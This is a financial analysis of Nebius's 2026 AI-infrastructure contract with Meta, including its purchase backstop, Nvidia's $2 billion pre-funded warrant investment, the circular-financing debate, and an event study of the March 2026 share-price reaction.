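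Nebius is due to deliver the first tranche of the $12 billion of capacity in early 2027, with more to follow. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) correctly described delivery as "starting in early 2027", but Reuters' *Nebius Signs AI Infrastructure Deals with Meta Worth up to $27 Billion* (2026) wrongly reported that Nebius would provide all of it "by 2027". The $12 billion is five years of rent, so Meta will still be paying it in the 2030s. A tranche that starts in early 2028, for example, would bring in rent until early 2033. The 2027 start explains why Nebius left its 2026 forecasts unchanged when it announced its largest contract.

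Spread evenly over five years, the dedicated orders bring in $2.4 billion a year, about four and a half times the group's 2025 revenue. The other $15 billion would add up to $3 billion a year. Nebius has not disclosed how many megawatts Meta gets or the price per megawatt, but the prices of Nebius's other contracts give an idea of the scale.

| Assumed revenue per megawatt per year | Dedicated capacity ($2.4 billion a year) | Other capacity (up to $3 billion a year) |
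|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 200 MW | 250 MW |
| $20 million | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| $25 million | 96 MW | 120 MW |

The lowest price is the average across Nebius's 2026 capacity, and the higher two are what AI cloud customers agreed to pay in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's price for dedicated capacity is probably in between. A hyperscaler that signs for five years and brings its own software should pay less than an AI start-up that signs for two. But if each megawatt costs $40 million to build and $6 million a year to run, Nebius needs $14 million per megawatt a year to break even over five years, before interest. Prices between $14 million and $20 million would put the dedicated capacity at 120 to 170 megawatts. The break-even price is uncertain because Vera Rubin machines may cost more than Blackwell ones, while a cluster with a single customer should cost less to run.

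Even 200 megawatts would be at most a fifth of what Nebius plans to add each year from 2027. Nebius therefore has to find other customers for most of its new capacity, and the second part of the Meta contract makes that less risky.

### How the purchase backstop works

The remaining $15 billion is a purchase backstop. It covers GPU clusters named in the contract, which Nebius intends to rent to other customers through its AI cloud. Meta must buy any unsold capacity in these clusters until five years after the machines first come into use.

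Suppose Nebius switches on a covered megawatt in July 2027 and rents it to an AI company for two years at $22.5 million a year. By July 2029 rents have fallen to $7 million a year and the AI company leaves. Meta would then have to take the megawatt for the remaining three years. If Meta's price were $14 million a year, Nebius would collect $42 million from Meta instead of $21 million on the open market. Over the five years, Nebius would collect $87 million with the backstop and $66 million without it. It needs $70 million to recover its costs, so it would make a $17 million profit instead of a $4 million loss.

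This example depends on two things Nebius has not stated, which are Meta's price and whether Meta's commitment covers capacity that another customer has used and given up. It probably does, because according to the filing Meta must buy for "the remainder" of the five years, an odd phrase if Meta could only take new machines. Nebius also hasn't said how long a machine must be unused before it counts as unsold, or how hard Nebius must first try to find another customer. Without such rules, Nebius could send capacity to Meta whenever Meta's price was above the market price.

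Meta's total bill therefore depends on how well Nebius sells to everyone else:

| What happens to the covered capacity | Meta pays for it ($ billion) | Meta's total under the contract ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius sells all of it for five years | 0 | 12.0 |
| Nebius sells half of it for five years | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Nebius sells all of it for two years, then none | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| Nebius never sells any of it | 15.0 | 27.0 |

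These figures spread the $15 billion evenly over five years and assume that Meta takes over capacity that other customers leave. Meta would pay at most $27 billion, and it would pay that much only if Nebius never rented any of the covered machines to other customers.

For Nebius, $27 billion is closer to a minimum. If it delivers everything and sells the covered capacity to other customers for at least Meta's price, it still collects $27 billion or more, but less of that comes from Meta. Volozh told investors in May 2026 that the contract was formally worth $27 billion but could be worth more to Nebius because it might help the company borrow against its equipment, according to Barchart's *Nebius Group Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Lenders worry that equipment will go unrented, and Meta has agreed to rent the covered capacity that other customers don't take.

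The Microsoft contract also has an "up to" figure, but Microsoft can choose whether to order the extra $2 billion, whereas Meta has no such choice about the $15 billion. If Microsoft declines, Nebius has no claim to the $2 billion.

### Who carries which risk

| Event | Dedicated capacity | Capacity under the backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Rents rise | Meta keeps its agreed price | Nebius can charge other customers more |
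| Rents fall or customers disappear | Meta still pays | Meta has to buy what Nebius doesn't sell |
| Another customer goes bankrupt | Does not apply | Probably Meta, once the machines are empty |
| Building costs more than planned | Nebius, unless the contract allows a price rise | Nebius |
| The site or the chips are late | Mostly Nebius | Nebius |
| The chips are worth little after five years | Nebius | Nebius |

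The two companies share the price risk on the dedicated capacity in the usual way. The backstop is much more favourable to Nebius, which keeps the gain if rents rise and passes much of the loss to Meta if they fall. This is a put option, the right to sell something at an agreed price, and buyers normally pay for such options.

Meta gets little capacity in return for its $15 billion commitment. In a shortage, when Meta would most want more machines, Nebius will sell the covered clusters to other customers. Meta will have to take them if there is a glut, when it could rent similar machines cheaply elsewhere. It seems to have offered the guarantee to get early Vera Rubin machines, which many other customers must also have wanted. Nebius described the commitment as made "in connection with access to these NVIDIA Vera Rubin deployments". Meta may also have got a lower price on the dedicated capacity,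 although Nebius has not said so.

Meta probably won't have to buy much in 2027. Nebius had sold all its 2026 capacity by February, and prices were still rising that summer. The backstop also makes it safer for Nebius to hold back 2027 capacity, because Meta will pay for the covered clusters if prices fall. The backstop should matter more from 2028, when the first cloud contracts on these machines start to expire and the hyperscalers' own new data centres may have eased the shortage.

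The guarantee covers only the named clusters, up to $15 billion, and ends five years after each machine comes into use. Nebius gets nothing under it for a cluster it fails to build.

### How much of the $27 billion counts as contracted revenue

Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are revenue that customers have contracted for and the company has not yet earned. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Did NBIS Beat Earnings?*, Nebius's RPO was $33.59 billion on 31 March 2026, two weeks after the Meta announcement.

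This figure almost certainly excludes the $15 billion backstop, because including it would have brought the three hyperscaler contracts alone to about $47 billion. The firm parts of those contracts total $32.4 billion. Nebius had earned some of that by the end of March, but at most about $0.6 billion, the entire group's revenue for the previous six months. The three contracts therefore account for at least $31.8 billion of the RPO, which leaves up to $1.8 billion for all other customers.

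The timing of the expected revenue supports the same conclusion. Nebius expects to earn 39% of its RPO, or $13.1 billion, between April 2028 and March 2030. The firm parts of the three contracts would bring in $13.0 billion over those two years if all their machines were running. The backstop would raise that to $19 billion.

Press and analyst reports often use much larger totals. S&P Global (2026) wrote in June that Nebius had "secured" more than $45 billion in long-term agreements. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) put the Meta and Microsoft deals at up to $46.4 billion, which is the maximum value of the Microsoft contract plus all $27 billion from Meta. Both totals include money that Meta may never have to pay. SiliconANGLE's total also includes $2 billion of extra orders that Microsoft may never place and leaves out Meta's first contract.

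Nebius's own total is more conservative and appears to exclude the backstop. When it reported second-quarter results in August, it put customer commitments at more than $40 billion, according to Rivkin's *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS)*. The RPO from March plus the second quarter's four large cloud deals, together worth over $4 billion, comes to about $38 billion, and smaller contracts could easily make up the difference. Including the backstop would have brought the total to well over $50 billion.

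### Why Meta rents

In March 2026, Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capex that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius secures $27B AI infrastructure commitment from Meta Platforms* (2026). By the end of July, Meta had raised the range to $130 billion to $145 billion, about twice its 2025 spending of $72.2 billion, according to an equity research note, *Nebius Group N.V. (NASDAQ: NBIS)* (2026). The $2.4 billion a year for the dedicated capacity is less than 2% of that planned spending, and the maximum of $5.4 billion a year is about 4%.

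With that much to spend, Meta most likely rents to get computing capacity sooner, as other hyperscalers do. Bloomberg linked the contract to Meta's effort to catch up with the best AI models, and a company trying to catch up gains a lot from having the newest chips some months earlier. The first Nebius contract fits this explanation especially well, since Meta took all the available capacity and had it running within three months. Meta also rents from CoreWeave, so it does not depend on Nebius alone.

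Meta, too, may value being able to leave when a rental contract ends. At the end of July, it declined to give a capex forecast for 2027, when the dedicated capacity starts to arrive. But it has to keep paying for five years whether or not it uses the machines.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, gave SiliconANGLE a different reason, arguing that Meta needs computing inside the European Union, where rules on storing and processing data are getting stricter. This is possible, as Nebius has sites in Finland and France, but there is little evidence for it. Nebius said only that the clusters would be in "multiple locations". The subsidiary that signed the contract, Nebius, Inc., also signed the Microsoft contract for New Jersey, and much of Nebius's new construction is in the United States.

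### Dependence on two customers

The contract adds little to Meta's computing but makes up a large part of Nebius's future business. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft and Meta together accounted for about 95% of Nebius's remaining performance obligations (RPO), the revenue it has under contract but has not yet recognized. By August, the new cloud deals had reduced the two companies' share of its customer commitments to about 80% at most. Futurum's *Nebius Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Show AI Cloud Capacity Scaling* reports that Nebius's managers call the hyperscaler contracts an addition to a diversified cloud business, which was a fair description of their goal for the company but not of its contracted revenue in March.

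Current revenue is less concentrated. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Nebius's largest customer supplied 33% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That share is about $324 million. Nebius did not name the customer in its filing, but it is most likely Microsoft. Meta's first contract should bring in only about $150 million a quarter. The Microsoft contract would bring in $870 million a quarter at full capacity, so $324 million would fit if a little over a third of that capacity had been in use on average. On these estimates, Microsoft and Meta together supplied nearly half of Nebius's revenue that quarter.

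That share is unlikely to fall quickly. Once all of Microsoft's machines are running, the two contracts from 2025 will bring in $4.1 billion a year. In August Nebius was still aiming for an ARR of $7 billion to $9 billion at the end of 2026, so the two customers would account for roughly half of that as well. Meta's dedicated capacity will then add another $2.4 billion a year, and Nebius will have to sell a lot to other customers just to keep the share steady.

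A neocloud that grows fast enough can quickly reduce its dependence on one customer, as CoreWeave did. Its largest customer supplied 67% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 30% a year later, although that customer may not have been the same company both times.

Microsoft and Meta are very unlikely to stop paying, so the greater risk to Nebius comes when their contracts end. The Microsoft contract and Meta's first one both expire around 2030 and 2031, when about $4 billion of yearly revenue will come up for renewal and the chips will be five years old. Meta's dedicated orders start to run out in 2032. Nebius could reduce this risk by signing more AI companies, but many of those lose money and pay their bills with investors' cash, so its customers would on average be less able to pay.

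### If Nebius delivers late

There is no sign that Nebius and Meta have changed the contract since March. In late August, the equity research note gave the same terms, with $12 billion of dedicated orders from early 2027 and the backstop for unsold capacity. The risk of delay has changed since then.

Under the March contract, Meta pays a lower monthly fee if capacity arrives late. Nebius has not disclosed the size of the discount or how long it lasts. The contract also has termination rights, but the filing doesn't describe them, so it is unclear whether Meta can cancel a late order as Microsoft can. If each five-year order starts when the machines do, a delay postpones Meta's payments but doesn't reduce the number of months it pays for. Nebius would still lose revenue to the discount and pay interest on machines that weren't earning anything. A month's delay to all the dedicated capacity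 would postpone $200 million of revenue.

This test applies first to the Microsoft contract. Nebius had delivered every tranche on schedule up to August, but in November it postponed the later phases of Vineland to the first half of 2027. Microsoft's last tranches were due at that site in 2026 and probably belong to the delayed phases. If so, Nebius will have to finish within the grace period or find machines for Microsoft elsewhere, although it has few to spare. Otherwise it could lose those tranches and their revenue.

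Nebius doesn't have to supply Meta's capacity from Vineland, but the schedule for Meta is also tight. Nebius expects to start installing Vera Rubin machines only around the turn of the year and then needs some months to get a cluster working. It can meet an "early 2027" start only if Nvidia ships on time and the first installations go smoothly.

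## Nvidia's $2 billion investment

On 11 March 2026, two days before Nebius signed the larger Meta contract, Nebius and Nvidia announced that Nvidia would invest $2 billion in Nebius and help it design and run its data centres. Nebius also depends on Nvidia to deliver the Vera Rubin machines for Meta on time.

### What Nvidia bought

Nvidia paid $2 billion for a pre-funded warrant, which lets a buyer pay nearly the full price of shares upfront and receive them later for a token amount. The warrant covers 21,065,936 Class A shares, the kind that trade on Nasdaq, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026). Nvidia therefore paid about $94.94 a share upfront, and would pay another $0.0001 a share, or about $2,107 in total, to receive them.

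Nvidia's warrant works much more like owning the shares than like an ordinary warrant. If Nebius's share price halves from $94.94, Nvidia loses $1 billion, and if it doubles, Nvidia gains $2 billion. An ordinary warrant pays off only if the share price rises above a set level, and otherwise the buyer loses only the small sum it cost. Nebius got the cash at once and never has to repay it or pay interest on it. In return, its existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company once Nvidia takes its shares.

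Nvidia bought its Nebius shares at almost no discount to the previous day's closing price. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026) reported that the shares were up 15% at $110.82 on the morning of the announcement, so the previous close must have been about $96. Nvidia paid 1 to 2% less than that, which was about four and a half times the $21 a share it had paid in December 2024.

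Nvidia agreed not to sell the warrant or the shares for six months, and it could not exercise the warrant before 11 September 2026. It is unclear whether Nvidia has exercised it since. Exercising the warrant would give Nvidia voting shares that it could sell on Nasdaq, but Nebius would receive only the $2,107.

### Why the stake is both 8.3% and 9.3%

Press reports in March put Nvidia's stake at 8.3%. In July, Nvidia disclosed a 9.3% stake to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), although it had not bought more shares in between. The percentages differ because they were calculated using different sets of shares.

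The March figure appears to be the warrant's 21.1 million shares divided by all the shares Nebius then had outstanding, which would have to be about 254 million. AP's *Nebius Group* (2025) reported a third-quarter 2025 loss of $119.6 million, or 47 cents a share, which implies about the same number. Because the 47 cents is rounded, the true number could be from 252 to 257 million, but the stake would still be between 8.2% and 8.4%.

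The July filing added 1,190,476 shares that Nvidia already owned, bringing the total to 22,256,412. At $21 each, those older shares would have cost $25 million, so they are almost certainly the ones from December 2024. The filing also measured the stake against Class A shares alone, which leaves out the shares with ten votes each, most of which belong to Volozh.

SEC rules treat an investor as the "beneficial owner" of any shares it can obtain within 60 days, as Arkolith's *Nvidia's Nebius Stake Turns on Warrant Clock* (2026) explains. On 13 July, Nvidia was exactly 60 days from the first date it could exercise its warrant. It therefore reported the stake that month, four months after paying for it and two months before it could receive the shares.

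| What the percentage measures | Nvidia's shares (million) | Total (million) | Nvidia's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant shares against all shares before exercise | 21.1 | 254 | 8.3% |
| All Nvidia's shares against Class A shares, including the warrant's | 22.3 | 239 | 9.3% |
| All Nvidia's shares against the whole company after exercise | 22.3 | 275 | 8.1% |
| Nvidia's votes against all votes after exercise | 22.3 | about 600 | 3.7% |

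The last two rows are estimates that assume Nebius has about 36 million ten-vote shares and issues no others. They describe Nvidia's position better than either published figure. Nvidia would own about a twelfth of Nebius but have less than 4% of the votes, so Volozh would keep control.

### What the partnership promises

The two companies agreed to work together in four areas:

- Nvidia gives Nebius early samples of new hardware, reviews its data-centre designs and helps it get the first machines running.
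- Nebius gets early access to several generations of Nvidia equipment, starting with the Rubin platform, Vera processors and BlueField storage systems.
- They develop software for running AI models and agents, using Nvidia's latest models and code libraries.
- Nebius uses Nvidia's tools to monitor the health of its GPUs and find faults across its clusters.

Early chip samples are probably the most useful part of the deal for Nebius. It designs its own servers and racks, so its engineers need to test a new chip before they can finish the machine around it. A company that buys complete servers can leave that work to the manufacturer. If early testing brings 100 megawatts of capacity into use a month sooner, Nebius would earn almost $190 million more at recent contract prices.

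The partnership may also have helped Nebius win the Meta contract. Meta wanted early Vera Rubin machines, and Nebius could show it had Nvidia's support in getting them. But the companies must have been negotiating both deals at the same time, so Meta's interest could equally have made Nebius more attractive to Nvidia.

The announcement included a target of more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030. At $40 million per megawatt, building 5 gigawatts would cost Nebius about $200 billion, and Nvidia's $2 billion would pay for 50 megawatts of it.

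| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| Nvidia pays about $2 billion | Binding and complete |
| Nebius delivers the shares when Nvidia exercises the warrant | Binding |
| Nvidia holds the warrant and shares for six months | Binding until 11 September 2026 |
| Nebius gets samples, design help and early access | Agreed, but with no published quantities or dates |
| Nebius installs more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030 | Target |

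The 5-gigawatt figure is a target, not an order for chips. Neither company is known to have promised the other a specific number of chips, and early access to a new platform does not guarantee Nebius a share of Nvidia's production. The target also adds little to Nebius's existing plans. If Nebius has nearly 1 gigawatt connected at the end of 2026 and adds just over 1 gigawatt a year as planned, it will reach 5 gigawatts at about the end of 2030.

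### The circular financing objection

Nebius spends about $1.6 billion of every $2 billion in capex on computing hardware, and most of that goes to Nvidia. Much of Nvidia's investment therefore returns to it as sales. Nvidia reports revenue and profit on the chips, but it has in effect exchanged them for Nebius shares. Investors who look only at the sales see a customer that wants chips, but not that Nvidia supplied the money to buy them.

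The investment could lead to much more than $2 billion in spending. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Nvidia's investments help neoclouds pay for the part of a project that lenders won't finance. If lenders cover 80% of the cost, $2 billion from Nvidia allows a neocloud to spend $10 billion. Nvidia's support also encourages other investors to buy the shares, so the neocloud can raise its next round on better terms and order more chips.

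Nvidia does this on a large scale. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* described the company as "something of a central bank" for these customers. By its July quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, and had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies. The $2 billion investment in Nebius is over a quarter of the direct investments, and CoreWeave received the same amount in January. Some of the guarantees require Nvidia to pay a landlord if a tenant defaults or to buy computing capacity itself, so they support demand for computing as well as chip purchases.

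Customers other than hyperscalers supplied 45% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July quarter, about $40 billion, according to Parekh. That was more than double the figure a year earlier. Most of these customers are neoclouds, but some are large companies that pay for chips out of their own profits. If the neoclouds could no longer raise money, Nvidia would lose sales, its shares in them would fall in value and it might have to pay out on its guarantees, all at once. *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Foroohar, 2026) likens this kind of lending and investing by a supplier to a Jenga tower.

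Critics can point to Firmus, an Australian neocloud that dropped its stock market listing in October 2026. Firmus had hoped to raise up to $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. John Pearce, who runs the investments of a large Australian pension fund, stayed out because he thought the price was too high, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang*. Nvidia was soon discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus. In June, it had already agreed to guarantee the company's purchase of an estimated $15 billion of servers containing at least 170,000 Nvidia GPUs. This fits the objection, since Nvidia was preparing to invest after outside investors had refused. But Pearce objected to the valuation, not the business, so the failed listing doesn't prove that Firmus lacked customers.

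Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that the "risk is limited" because Nvidia could send the chips to other customers and its commitments would not all fall due together. The $164.5 billion is a maximum, which Nvidia would owe only if very many customers failed. But her point about other customers works best when a single neocloud gets into trouble, because in a general slump the other customers would have too many chips as well.

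Nvidia also has a reason to support neoclouds that is unrelated to inflating demand. Its largest customers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are designing their own chips. If neoclouds grow, Nvidia will have more customers that run entirely on its hardware, and the hyperscalers will have less power over its prices. Investing in neoclouds would be rational for Nvidia even if it already had a buyer for every chip it made.

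### How much of Nebius's growth Nvidia paid for

The objection is much weaker for Nebius than for Firmus, because most of Nebius's money doesn't come from Nvidia. Yicai's Chinese news brief *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (12 November 2026) reported that Nebius expected capital expenditure of about $27 billion for the year. Nvidia's $2 billion would cover about 7% of that, or 3% of the planned spending for 2026 and 2027 together.

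| Amount | $ billion | Multiple of Nvidia's $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Customer prepayments expected in 2026 | Over 9 | Over 4.5 |
| Capex, first nine months of 2026 | 15.4 | 8 |
| Capex expected for all of 2026 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Firm value of the Microsoft and Meta contracts | 32.4 | 16 |
| All customer commitments, August 2026 | Over 40 | Over 20 |
| Capex expected for 2027 | 40–45 | 20–22.5 |

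The investment looked larger in March, before Nebius had collected most of that year's prepayments, than it did by November. Nebius had spent $2.1 billion on capital expenditure in the previous quarter, so Nvidia's money was enough for about three months at that pace. The investment may well have helped Nebius expand sooner, even though it paid for only a small part of the expansion.

Borrowing makes the comparison less favourable to Nebius. If Nvidia's $2 billion supported $10 billion of spending, it would have contributed to more than a third of the 2026 total. But customer prepayments also reduce how much Nebius has to borrow, and Volozh (2026) told shareholders after the second quarter that he expected more than $9 billion in prepayments that year. In July, Nebius also borrowed more than the full cost of one group of GPUs against a customer's contract, so it did not need Nvidia's money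 to persuade lenders to finance that project.

The largest customers also have plenty of money of their own. In June 2026, IO Fund's *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* put Microsoft and Meta's commitments to neoclouds at more than $120 billion. That total probably includes Meta's $15 billion backstop, but over $100 billion remains without it. IO Fund also reported a sceptical explanation, that hyperscalers rent to move costs from capital to operating expenses. That might make them less likely to renew when their contracts end, but their demand still isn't circular, because they pay the rent with money from advertising, software and their other businesses.

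Nebius's AI start-up customers are weaker evidence against the critics. Nvidia has invested in Reflection and Cohere, two of the four companies that signed large cloud deals with Nebius in the second quarter. When they pay Nebius, some of the money may have come from Nvidia, and Nebius then spends much of it on Nvidia chips. The start-ups do want the computing, since they could have spent the money on something else. But how much they can buy depends on continued funding from investors, including Nvidia.

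### What would show whether the demand is real

Nebius's fully rented machines and record auction price in mid-2026 suggest that Nvidia had not paid for chips that nobody needed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts", but he sells the chips, so the rentals and auction price are much better evidence. They show that customers wanted the computing in 2026, but not that they could pay for it without new money from investors.

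A better test would be the share of Nebius's revenue that comes from customers Nvidia neither funds nor guarantees. Microsoft and Meta together probably supplied nearly half of revenue in the third quarter. If Nvidia-funded start-ups made up most of the rest, and their share grew, the objection would become stronger even as Nebius's sales rose. The start-ups' own sales would then matter most, because a start-up that can pay for its computing from its own revenue no longer needs Nvidia's money.

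Nebius's next rounds of financing will also provide evidence. If banks keep lending against its contracts without a guarantee from Nvidia, they are relying on Nebius's customers to pay. A second large investment from Nvidia would support the critics if other investors had already refused, as in the talks with Firmus. The investment would be ambiguous if others were still willing to buy, since Nvidia might just want a larger stake in a growing company.

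It would also help to know the prices and payment terms Nebius gets from Nvidia. If Nvidia gave Nebius discounts or extra time to pay that similar customers didn't get, its support would exceed the $2 billion, and some of Nebius's orders might depend on that support.

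## How the market reacted in March 2026

Nebius shares rose 16% on 11 March 2026, when Nvidia announced its $2 billion investment, and 15% on 16 March, when Nebius announced the larger Meta contract. On 17 March Nebius said it planned to borrow $3.75 billion, and the shares lost four fifths of the previous day's gain.

The prices below come from Stoculator's *Nebius Group N.V. (NBIS) NASDAQ*. The last column shows how shares of CoreWeave, the closest comparable company, moved on the same days, according to Stoculator's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV) NASDAQ*.

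| March 2026 | News about Nebius | Nebius close | Nebius change | CoreWeave change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 | | $96.43 | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| Wednesday 11 | Nvidia's investment | $112.00 | +16.1% | +9.4% |
| Thursday 12 | | $108.04 | −3.5% | −2.6% |
| Friday 13 | Nebius and Meta sign, without announcing it | $112.95 | +4.5% | +1.6% |
| Monday 16 | Meta contract announced | $129.85 | +15.0% | +5.9% |
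| Tuesday 17 | Note sale announced | $116.33 | −10.4% | −4.4% |
| Wednesday 18 | Terms of the notes set | $118.56 | +1.9% | +0.9% |

Nebius's market value rose by about $4.3 billion on 16 March, based on 254 million shares. Reuters put the company's value at $28.6 billion at Friday's close, which it gave as $112.50, 45 cents too low. Those figures imply 254 million shares, as does Nvidia's 8.3% stake. The rise would be $4.6 billion if the count included the 21 million shares that Nvidia had paid for but not yet received.

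The rise in Nebius's share price on 11 March added about $4.0 billion to its market value, twice what Nvidia was investing. Nvidia's cash can't explain the increase, because Nvidia was getting shares worth about as much as it paid. Investors must have valued the partnership itself, or taken Nvidia's decision to invest as a sign that Nebius was worth more than they had thought.

### Why reports of the jump differ

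Press reports of the rise in Nebius's share price on 16 March range from 13% to more than 15%, mostly because reporters checked the price at different times. Bloomberg published a story on the deal at 6:26 a.m. New York time, three hours before the market opened, so investors were already trading on the news when the day's first reports of the rise appeared.

| Time on 16 March | Price | Rise from $112.95 |
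|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened | | 14% to over 15% |
| First trade of the session | $124.75 | 10.4% |
| Lowest price | $124.42 | 10.2% |
| RTTNews report during the day | $128.25 | 13.5% |
| Highest price | $132.30 | 17.1% |
| Close | $129.85 | 15.0% |

The early figures come from The Next Web and Reuters. Few people trade before the market opens, so a few orders can move the price a lot. About a third of the early gain was gone by the first regular trade. TechRepublic's *Meta Strikes Massive AI Deal with Nebius Worth Up to $27B* reported a rise of more than 13% in early trading, close to the 13.5% in RTTNews' *Nebius Shares Climb 14% On Expanded Meta AI Infrastructure Agreement*. Any figure from 10% to 17% would have been correct at some point in the session. Measuring from Reuters' starting price of $112.50 changes the 15.0% gain to 15.4%.

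### Separating the news from the market

Some of the 15% would probably have happened without Meta, because most technology shares rose that day. Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a piece of news from the general movement of the market:

*Abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

The expected return is the return the share would probably have had without the news. The simplest estimate is the return of a market index on the same day. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) put the Nasdaq Composite's rise on 16 March at 1.2%. Subtracting this from Nebius's return that day gives an abnormal return of 13.7 percentage points.

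That estimate assumes Nebius normally moves as much as the index, but risky shares usually move more. Event studies therefore multiply the index's return by the share's beta, which measures how far the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. The beta should come from a period before the news.

Published betas for Nebius differ widely. MarketBeat's *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS) Shares Up 15% After Analyst Upgrade* gives 4.02, while EODHD, a financial data company, gives 1.149. The shares had been trading again for only 17 months and had jumped sharply several times on company news, so the beta can change a lot with the period chosen. Using a beta of 1.149 hardly changes the result, but using 4.02 raises the expected return to 4.9%.

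CoreWeave is another possible benchmark. It also rents out Nvidia chips, so its share price should respond to most of the same general news about AI.

| Benchmark for 16 March | Expected return | Abnormal return (percentage points) | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 1.2% | 13.7 | 3.9 |
| Semiconductor index | 2.0% | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| Nasdaq with a beta of 4.02 | 4.9% | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| CoreWeave | 5.9% | 9.1 | 2.6 |

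The CoreWeave comparison probably subtracts too much. CoreWeave also rents computing to Meta, and a large Meta order for one neocloud suggests that others may get orders too. If the Nebius contract lifted CoreWeave's shares, subtracting their rise removes part of the contract's effect on Nebius. News of Nvidia's investment in Nebius had just lifted the shares of several competitors, according to Schwab Network's *NBIS Rallies on NVDA Investment, Lifts CRWV, IREN & Other Neocloud Stocks* (2026).

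Even a jump of 9 percentage points is far outside the normal range for Nebius, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In the 34 trading days up to 8 September 2025, the shares moved by 2.4% on a median day and by more than 7.4% only once, according to TipRanks' *Nebius Group (NBIS) Historical Prices*.

An event study measures only the surprise in the news. If some investors had already expected a large contract, the share price already reflected part of its value before 16 March. Nebius's shares rose 4.5% on the Friday when the companies signed, three times as much as CoreWeave's. But moves of that size are common for Nebius, and trading was only slightly busier than average, so this is weak evidence that anyone knew about the deal in advance.

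The result also depends on how many days the study covers. From Friday's close to Tuesday's, Nebius rose only 3.0%, against 1.7% for the Nasdaq and 1.2% for CoreWeave. One reason to count both days is that Nebius has to raise money to build what Meta ordered, so the cost of raising it is part of the cost of the contract. But the notes also pay for data centres unrelated to Meta. The contract's value to shareholders probably lies between the two-day figure and the larger one-day figure.

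### Other news on 16 March

The broader market rose mainly because oil became cheaper. Crude had climbed above $100 a barrel the week before because of the war in Iran, and it fell 5.4% on Monday after a report that several countries would escort ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Comparing Nebius's share price move with the Nasdaq's removes most of this effect.

Nvidia also opened its annual conference, GTC, that day. In his keynote, Jensen Huang said he expected at least $1 trillion of orders for Blackwell and Rubin systems by 2027, compared with the $500 billion by 2026 that he had forecast in 2025. The new forecast can explain little of Nebius's rise, although it is good news for companies that rent out these chips. By the first trade, before Huang spoke, Nebius had already made 70% of its gain. CoreWeave's shares were almost unchanged during the session, opening at $85.87 and closing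 at $85.86. Nvidia's shares rose just 1.6%.

CoreWeave is a less reliable benchmark because it had its own news at the conference. Reuters' *CoreWeave announces AI cloud platform expansion at NVIDIA GTC 2026 conference* (2026) reported that the company expected to have Vera Rubin machines in use in the second half of the year. Reuters also reported that Meta might lay off up to 20% of its staff as its AI costs rose. Meta's shares gained 2.2%, but the layoffs would make little difference to Nebius.

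The effect of the analysts' reports is harder to separate from that of the contract. Three firms published higher price targets or new "buy" ratings for Nebius on the same day. MarketBeat's headline credited the jump to an "analyst upgrade" by one of them, BWS Financial, but BWS had raised only its target and kept its existing rating. D.A. Davidson's report discussed the Meta contract, so it was a response to the news and probably alerted some investors who had missed it. Citi's first report on Nebius would have taken weeks to write and may have attracted some buyers by itself, though the daily prices can't show how many.

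### What the contract was worth

Nebius's market value rose by $4.3 billion on news of a contract with a headline value of $27 billion. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Meta's payments come years later and Nebius has to spend most of the money on building and running the machines.

The first step is to convert future payments into their present value. A dollar due in 2030 is worth less than a dollar today, since an investor could earn a return in the meantime and the payment might never come. For five equal yearly payments, each made at the end of the year and starting from a contract that begins a year from now, the formula is:

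*Present value = R ÷ (1 + r) × [1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵] ÷ r*

R is the yearly revenue and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors require. For the committed $12 billion, R is $2.4 billion, and the present value at a 12% discount rate is $7.7 billion. The full $27 billion has a present value of $17.4 billion on the same basis.

Both the rate and the timing are assumptions. Shareholders might want 12% or more from a company as risky as Nebius, while a bank lending against Meta's payments would accept a much lower rate. Delivery also comes in tranches, so some revenue will start more than a year after the announcement.

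| Assumption | Firm $12 billion | Full $27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, starting in one year | $7.7 billion | $17.4 billion |
| 8%, starting in one year | $8.9 billion | $20.0 billion |
| 16%, starting in one year | $6.8 billion | $15.2 billion |
| 12%, starting in two years | $6.9 billion | $15.5 billion |

The rise in market value equals 55% of the present value of the deal's firm revenue, or 25% if the backstop is included. The lower figure is a doubtful measure of the reaction because investors already expected Nebius to sell the covered capacity to someone. Meta's promise to take what is left removes some of the risk that those sales will fall through, but it doesn't add $15 billion to investors' forecasts.

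Even 55% of revenue is a lot, because shareholders only benefit from what remains after costs. Suppose Nebius spends $40 million per megawatt to build the dedicated capacity, as its later figures imply, and $6 million per megawatt a year to run it. If Meta pays $20 million per megawatt a year, the $12 billion requires 120 megawatts, which cost $4.8 billion to build. After building and running costs, the contract's present value to Nebius is about $1.1 billion at the 12% discount rate. If Meta pays $17 million per megawatt a year, the contract is worth nothing, and at $14 million it loses $1.7 billion.

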